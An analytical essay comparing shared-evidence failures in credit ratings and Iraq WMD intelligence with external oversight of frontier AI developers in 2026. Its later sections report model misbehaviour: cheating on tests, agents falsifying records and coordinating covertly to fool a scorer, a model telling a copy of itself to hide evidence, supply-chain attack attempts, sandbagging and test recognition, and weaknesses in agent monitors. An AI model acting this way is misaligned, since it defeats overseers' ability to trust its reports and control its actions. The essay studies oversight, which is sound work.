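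Issuers' payments to rating agencies help to explain why the ratings were too high, and capital rules based on ratings help to explain why so many supervisors and investors acted on them. A change in the rules gives more direct evidence of their effect. In 2002 American regulators reduced the capital that banks needed for commercial mortgage securities with the top two ratings. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2018) reports that investors then accepted lower yields on these securities relative to corporate bonds, but not on lower-rated ones, which the change did not affect. General optimism about property should have lowered yields on both.

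Plain misjudgment is harder to rule out, because supervisors without ratings might also have assumed that house prices would keep rising. But the agencies' mistake seems to have been easier to find than most of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases. According to Coval and colleagues, staff at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a call in March 2007 what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely. Any supervisor could have asked the same question years earlier. The answer might not have persuaded them that prices would fall, but it would have shown how much the model depended on prices not falling.

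### Replacing the ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered American federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula for most securities made from pools of loans. The formula accounts for late payments in the pool and the protection that junior slices provide. This change removed the issuers' influence over the input, but a flaw in the formula would affect every bank that used it. Most other countries kept ratings in their bank rules.

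The act did not apply to the state regulators who supervise insurers, but they had already begun to replace ratings for mortgage securities. In 2009 their national association hired Pimco, an investment company, to estimate the losses on each home-mortgage security that insurers held. A year later it hired BlackRock, another investment company, to do the same for commercial mortgages. The new capital charge depends on how the expected loss compares with the value in the insurer's accounts. If the model predicts that a $100 bond will repay $65, an insurer that has already written the bond down to $60 faces a low charge, while one that still values it at $95 faces a high charge.

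Regulators now chose the assessor, so issuers could no longer shop for a lenient one. However, insurers that had relied on up to three agencies now relied on one modelling firm for each type of mortgage. Both firms also invested in mortgage securities for their clients, which created a different possible conflict of interest.

Bo Becker and Marcus Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, calculated that the change had cut the capital insurers needed for these securities from about $19 billion to less than $4 billion by 2012. This was mainly because the new charges covered little more than the losses the models predicted, whereas the old ones had included a buffer against unexpected losses, rather than because the models were optimistic. In a later study with Farzad Saidi, *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022), they found that insurers became much more likely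 to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. This should reduce the forced selling that Persaud feared, but the lower charges leave insurers with less protection if the modelling firms are wrong.

Banks' own models remained in use, and they were less alike than critics had feared. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same borrowers. Differences between the models could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. But different models can still share a bias. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn et al., 2022) found that German banks using their own models, which shared an incentive to hold less capital, systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they stood to gain more.

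In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which those requirements are based, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. A bank that underestimates its risks then faces a minimum that it did not calculate itself. Outside the United States, though, the standard method still depends partly on credit ratings.

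## Iraq's weapons: many agencies, few sources

Intelligence analysts who studied Iraq before the invasion of March 2003 often couldn't tell whether two reports came from the same person, whereas financial supervisors before the 2008 crisis knew that they were all using ratings from the same three companies. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme since 1991.

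Iraq's weapons were a false alarm rather than a miss, but several agencies made the same mistake, and official inquiries could read the secret files to find out why. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), it found that the prewar estimate had overstated its main judgments or lacked the evidence for them. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry produced the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). The most detailed account of how the American claims developed is the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge.

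### One man, almost a hundred reports

One of the estimate's two most alarming claims was that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. Almost all the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Germany's Federal Intelligence Service questioned him at length, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, which cites a newspaper investigation. The Germans passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose human-intelligence branch sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

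The DIA branch saw its job as passing on information and left analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They thought it was, and went from writing in earlier estimates that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating with "high confidence" in the October 2002 estimate that it had them.

Hardly anyone who relied on Curveball had met him. The Germans refused the Americans access, saying he spoke no English and wouldn't talk to Americans. The only American official known to have met him before the war was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA. They met in May 2000 so that the Americans could look for medical evidence of a germ accident Curveball said he had witnessed. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a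 hangover. The CIA could not question him until March 2004. He couldn't explain the discrepancies in his story, and travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories, but the other three had supplied only one report each. One of them later withdrew his claim. Another, who came through an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The DIA had warned about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

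Circular reporting occurs when one source reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst counts it as several sources. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratories exist, and that each report is three times as likely to appear if they do. Four independent reports should raise her confidence to about 99%, but only to 75% if all four repeat the same man's story. CIA reports at the time usually didn't show whether a series of reports came from one source or several, so she might not know which figure was right.

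Foreign agencies made the problem worse. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service also received Curveball's reports about mobile laboratories. According to The Independent, the Butler inquiry found that the main evidence that Iraq had recently made germ weapons would not have existed if the service had been able to question him directly from 2000. An American analyst could easily have mistaken the British assessment for evidence from a second source. The WMD Commission concluded that such extensive sharing of intelligence was one reason Western services seemed to agree about Iraq.

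Some of the supposed confirmation of Curveball's account came from his own words. In a December 2002 memorandum, the CIA said that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a replica and only drawings existed. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) explains that a contractor had based the drawings on the processes Curveball described, and that a laboratory had judged them workable. At most, this showed that his design could be built.

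Curveball's story also affected judgments about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In autumn 2002 a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but didn't think it was very important, because he assumed that the agencies had other sources for the same claim. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Secretary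 of State Colin Powell about these doubts before he presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both American inquiries found that this part of his speech relied mainly on Curveball.

### The dispute over aluminium tubes

The agencies did disagree about the estimate's other alarming claim, which concerned nuclear weapons. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

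The dissenters were right. In 1996 Iraq had declared to international inspectors that it made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. But the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to be the expert on conventional weapons, told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. This made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges, although the center's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

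The October estimate recorded the dissents but said that most agencies believed the tubes were compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had the same weight in the discussion as the Energy Department, although it knew much less about centrifuges. The agencies' reasons were also incompatible:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
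|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes, but they would not have said so without the tubes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | At most, a limited effort |

The Energy Department's vote therefore strengthened a conclusion whose main argument it rejected. The department's other evidence was thin, consisting largely of Iraq's attempts to buy equipment that also had civilian uses and a report that it was seeking uranium from Niger. One of the department's analysts told the commission that before the war the department hadn't wanted to say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

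A slower process might have exposed the contradiction. The agencies normally take several months to write such an estimate, but Congress had asked for this one within three weeks. The expert committee on nuclear intelligence tried and failed to meet about the tubes in the weeks before the agencies met to agree on the text. The public saw even less of the uncertainty. Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, reported the Senate committee's finding that the unclassified version exaggerated the evidence given to Congress days earlier.

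Overlap among the agencies produced the right answer about the tubes, which the Energy Department had in 2001. A rule letting any one agency keep a disputed claim out of the estimate would have excluded the claim about the tubes, but it would also make it easy for a single mistaken agency to suppress a real warning. A less drastic remedy would have been to set out each agency's reasons and expertise side by side.

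### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. According to the commission, most inspectors also thought that Iraq had kept some banned weapons. Unlike the analysts in Washington, they could visit the sites, take samples and question the people who worked there.

A few days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf, the site Curveball had described, and found that the wall in the satellite images was real and blocked the route. Their samples showed no trace of germ weapons. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for biological and chemical weapons, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories, but that Iraq had still not accounted for some of its old weapons and he needed months more. His team also found that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the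 range the UN allowed. This showed that the inspectors could detect violations, which makes their failure to find laboratories more informative.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. That same day, its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in three months of inspections.

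The IAEA also exposed the Niger story, without needing access to Iraq. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed uranium sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted them, but the CIA kept answering questions about the sale for months without examining the documents. When the IAEA received copies, it immediately saw that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA had no better evidence than the CIA, but it caught the mistake because it examined them.

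By March 2003 the inspectors' evidence should have lowered confidence in both of the estimate's most alarming claims, though it wasn't conclusive. A few months without a discovery couldn't prove that a large country had no hidden weapons, and Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. The CIA kept to its view of the tubes, and the invasion began less than two weeks after Blix and ElBaradei reported.

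### Rival teams with the same evidence

Another way to challenge a shared assumption is competitive analysis, in which rival teams work separately on the same question. The best-known example dates from 1976. Critics thought the CIA had underestimated the Soviet Union, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the agency's secret evidence. The historian Richard Pipes led the most famous panel, usually called Team B, which studied Soviet aims. The organisers deliberately chose members with a grim view of the Soviet Union.

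Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It suggested that they might already have deployed a new system for detecting submarines without sound, though it had found no evidence of one. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's critique of the exercise, *Team B* (1993).

Pipes maintained that the panel had corrected the CIA's habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Questioning that assumption was useful, but a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its missile forces. A more pessimistic team was likely to push those estimates further from the truth. The Senate Intelligence Committee had complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

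The WMD Commission still recommended more competitive analysis, provided that the rival teams did more than take a harder line. For Iraq, a useful rival team would have argued that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons, a possibility the agencies had not examined in a single paper in twelve years. Similarly, an AI oversight panel made up entirely of people who expect a model to be dangerous may be as predictable as the developer's own staff.

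### Would better procedure have found the truth?

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the inquiries overestimated what better procedures could have achieved. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that the estimate's general conclusion was a reasonable inference from Iraq's record. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, concealed a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and obstructed inspectors afterwards. The simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. More careful analysts would have been less certain, but Jervis doubted they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

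The commission's findings support much of this. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had halted his weapons programmes. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to believe he was still dangerous. When he told his own generals in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still believed it had them. If the generals couldn't work it out, another agency in Washington probably wouldn't have helped.

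Jervis's argument is much weaker for the specific claims. Analysts could have established on technical grounds whether the tubes fitted an Iraqi rocket, and several people had good reasons to distrust Curveball. Without the claims based on the tubes and Curveball, the estimate might have said, as earlier assessments had, that Iraq could have biological weapons and that nobody had seen firm evidence of a nuclear programme. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the war.

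Political pressure is another possible shared cause. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any analyst's judgment, and the analysts denied that it had. But they knew war was likely, and some said managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus. Admitting the mistake could also damage an analyst's career. CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency had been duped were forced out of their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

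### New rules for sources and dissent

The agencies began changing their rules before the inquiries had finished. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its human sources, which should make it easier to tell whether a second report confirms the first or repeats the same source. The DIA began attaching warnings about fabricators to the original reports. Agencies that collect intelligence now had to review the reliability of any source used in a National Intelligence Estimate. A law passed in December 2004 also required the agencies to consider alternative explanations.

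One directive in 2007 required analysts to explain their uncertainty and separate their assumptions from their evidence, and another required them to cite and describe their sources. By then, estimates were also supposed to show disagreements between agencies, and the reasons for them, prominently in the summary that busy officials read.

An estimate on Iran later that year is somewhat encouraging. The agencies reversed their 2005 position and said that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in autumn 2003. In 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran's coordinated work had taken place before the end of 2003, though some activities had continued until 2009. The estimate was therefore broadly right, and the agencies had shown that they could abandon a shared assumption. But they had also obtained new intelligence in 2007, so the rules may not explain the reversal.

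Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could apply the new analytical standards consistently. In *Better Together*, 15 raters used them to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters often disagreed, but group averages were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. This is modest support for overlapping reviewers, but it doesn't show that higher-scoring reports are more accurate. No public study has measured whether circular reporting has become less common.

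The sourcing rules also depend on what other governments will reveal. Foreign services feared leaks, so they refused to identify the fourth source on mobile laboratories or the source that supposedly confirmed the Niger sale. An analyst can describe such a source as unidentified, but she can't tell whether he is also the source of another report she has already counted.

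## How much AI overseers depend on evidence from developers

AI overseers usually know where their evidence comes from, whereas intelligence analysts may not. The developer either produced the evidence or decided who could produce it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example.

### From OpenAI's tests to a regulator's file

OpenAI chose and ran the first tests of Astra and described the results in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI also reported unflattering findings, including that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But a mistake in a system card can spread to anyone who relies on it. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on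 HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

Apollo Research had about three days to test Astra, according to a blog post by the software company MindStudio. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol had. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* summarises a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that Astra sometimes went beyond its task even when the instructions spelled out the limits. In simulations, Astra sometimes attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The system card covered both Apollo's and UK AISI's results, but on 28 September UK AISI also reported on its own website that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

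CAISI, the American testing center, has stopped publishing its research, so a developer's system card may be the only public record of its tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, included results from CAISI, the British institute and the contractor Irregular.

METR lists no evaluation of Astra, but METR (2026) described in unusual detail the terms on which it tested Sol. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to its chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran its own tests under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. Both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the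 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

| Evidence | Who chose and ran the tests | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Apollo's tests of Astra | Apollo | OpenAI, in its system card |
| The British institute's tests of Astra | The institute | OpenAI and the institute |
| METR's tests of Sol | METR | METR, with OpenAI's approval |

METR chose and ran its own main test, which estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded that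 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but to reach that verdict it needed benchmark scores from OpenAI, Sol's developer, as well as the long-term trend.

Regulators are further from the original evidence. The EU's AI Office relies largely on what developers report. California instead sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

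Aviation authorities relied on a similar chain of evidence for the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017 and left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. Foreign authorities largely accepted the American certificate instead of repeating the analysis. During development, Boeing had given a flight-control system called MCAS more power to push the nose down, and key FAA staff did not know the extent of the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, so the foreign approvals had the same gap. Having several authorities was more useful after the second crash, when they could act without evidence from Boeing. China grounded the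 aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March.

### Reading, testing and working inside

Outsiders with the least access can read only what a developer has published. A developer can also show a reviewer the unredacted version of a report, as Anthropic did when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer can then judge whether the public version leaves out anything important, but still depends mostly on the developer's account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that another Anthropic report relied substantially on evidence from internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects.

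An evaluator that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust the developer's account of the results, but it still needs the right version of the model and enough time. The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists much shorter periods. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong.

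Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Declining was better than giving a hurried all-clear, which readers might have counted as one more independent check.

Developers have also let evaluators attack their internal defences. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks looking for ways around the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. David Rein had earlier found weaknesses in Anthropic's systems while working inside the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Evaluators embedded in a company have the most access, and some arrangements let them see roughly what an employee sees.

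More access to a developer's models and records doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more independent of that developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR needed no permission to test them, but it had no access to the companies' internal records.

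### What outsiders have found

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not meet both conditions.

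Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that a model is safe if it is unable to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they objected that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both companies had access to an important system, and ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change. An AI model that writes software could be in the same position. The reviewers' definition of severe harm includes losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to support their objection.

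The reviewers found this gap using only public information, but that information left other questions open. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case when deciding to release the model. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on the draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. DeepMind may have had good answers to these questions, but reviewers who see only published documents can't tell whether missing evidence exists, even if they can find flaws in an argument.

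The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw much more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The team received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But OpenAI chose the period they would examine, and the investigation did not cover the company's own response or agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

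Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Those that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small experiments in falsification.

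The way OpenAI selected the records affected what the investigators understood. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a frequent term on the message board, was a stage of a project. OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, and the investigators then learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra records after the investigators pointed out the limits of the first set.

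There was far too much material for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, did much of the analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have. A fault in Sol could therefore have affected both the attack and the investigators' account of it.

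OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from chains of thought. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their editing decisions.

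The British institute has more control over its own tests. It can compare models from rival companies on the same suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute deliberately switched on the internet connection for its July test. Agents took unsanctioned action online 19 times in 122 attempts, according to a technical paper that Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise through a supply-chain attack. It opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the person who maintained an open-source project. The attempts failed, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. UK AISI called the behaviour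 "possible, sustained, and new". The institute had its own evidence of trouble, though not the first, since Anthropic had begun finding break-ins in its own test records only days before.

### Models that recognise a test

If a dangerous model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, it could pass tests that the developer, an evaluator and a government institute each designed separately and ran properly. Such a model is one of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases, so extra testers would add little.

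Measurements in 2026 suggest that this problem is growing. METR saw substantial signs that Sol was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but according to MindStudio's account of the system card, evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

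METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it makes a drop in misbehaviour hard to interpret, since the model might really have improved.

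Testers can make a finding of no problems more informative by making the test realistic enough that the model can't easily recognise it. The British institute put four models to work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. According to Nexairi, it found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. The institute built the test on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed, so it still relied partly on a developer's work.

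Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that transparency stops being the right remedy once a model can detect a test and adjust its behaviour. Experts can check a simple sentencing tool once the company discloses its secret formula, but Rost says that even full access to a frontier model's parameters and training logs doesn't solve the problem. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on personal ratings of six governance arrangements. It seems too pessimistic, because OpenAI's internal incident records revealed, for example, that Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

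Records of real use are valuable because they show what a model did outside a formal test, but the developer holds them. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems. Overseers who try to avoid being misled by a model therefore depend more on its developer.

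### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations and announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, which now works with both companies.

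| Arrangement | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with access similar to the company's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; approved staff only | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
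| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a broader study of monitoring is under discussion | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

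Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. A more basic difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR's terms are the most generous Anthropic offers. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

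Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on its narrow scope. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI could often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that its first assignment for METR was narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the programme but noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

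OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and Anthropic had agreed to something close to it a month earlier. A narrow assignment does help assessors focus. Apollo's six people have four months to examine a few specific claims, while METR's six at Anthropic could spend much of their time deciding what to read. But OpenAI largely decides which questions get this attention, so a danger outside all four assignments could go unexamined.

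### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees sometimes know things that are missing from the records a company selects. The Hugging Face investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom said the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigation period OpenAI had set began on 26 June, so the investigators might never have learned this from the records alone.

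In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with that investigation. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety, but he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. He later said Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

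People who have lost their jobs may not be impartial about their former employer. But the published terms support their main complaint, since an ordinary employee can use Slack and talk to colleagues who aren't on an approved list. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators as a result.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also limits what evaluators can do with information from staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep rumours out of the reports, and Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a danger without her managers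 finding out would do better to go to a regulator or a reporter.

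## Evaluators, staff and funders shared by AI oversight bodies

The non-profit METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, giving the two rivals some of their closest outside scrutiny. Few other organisations could do this work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the developers as turning to a handful of small groups. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

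A shared evaluator can compare companies. METR's report on rogue deployments covered four rival developers, none of which would show its internal records to the others. An evaluator who has seen how one company monitors its agents also knows what to ask the next company.

The drawback is that METR can miss the same flaw at both companies. Suppose both companies' models have the same dangerous flaw, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of using a method that can't detect it. Two independent evaluators would both miss the flaw 1% of the time. One evaluator using the same method at both companies would miss it at both 10% of the time. The average number of misses is the same, but with a shared evaluator, a discovery at one company is less likely to alert the other. Such an alert occurred in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records.

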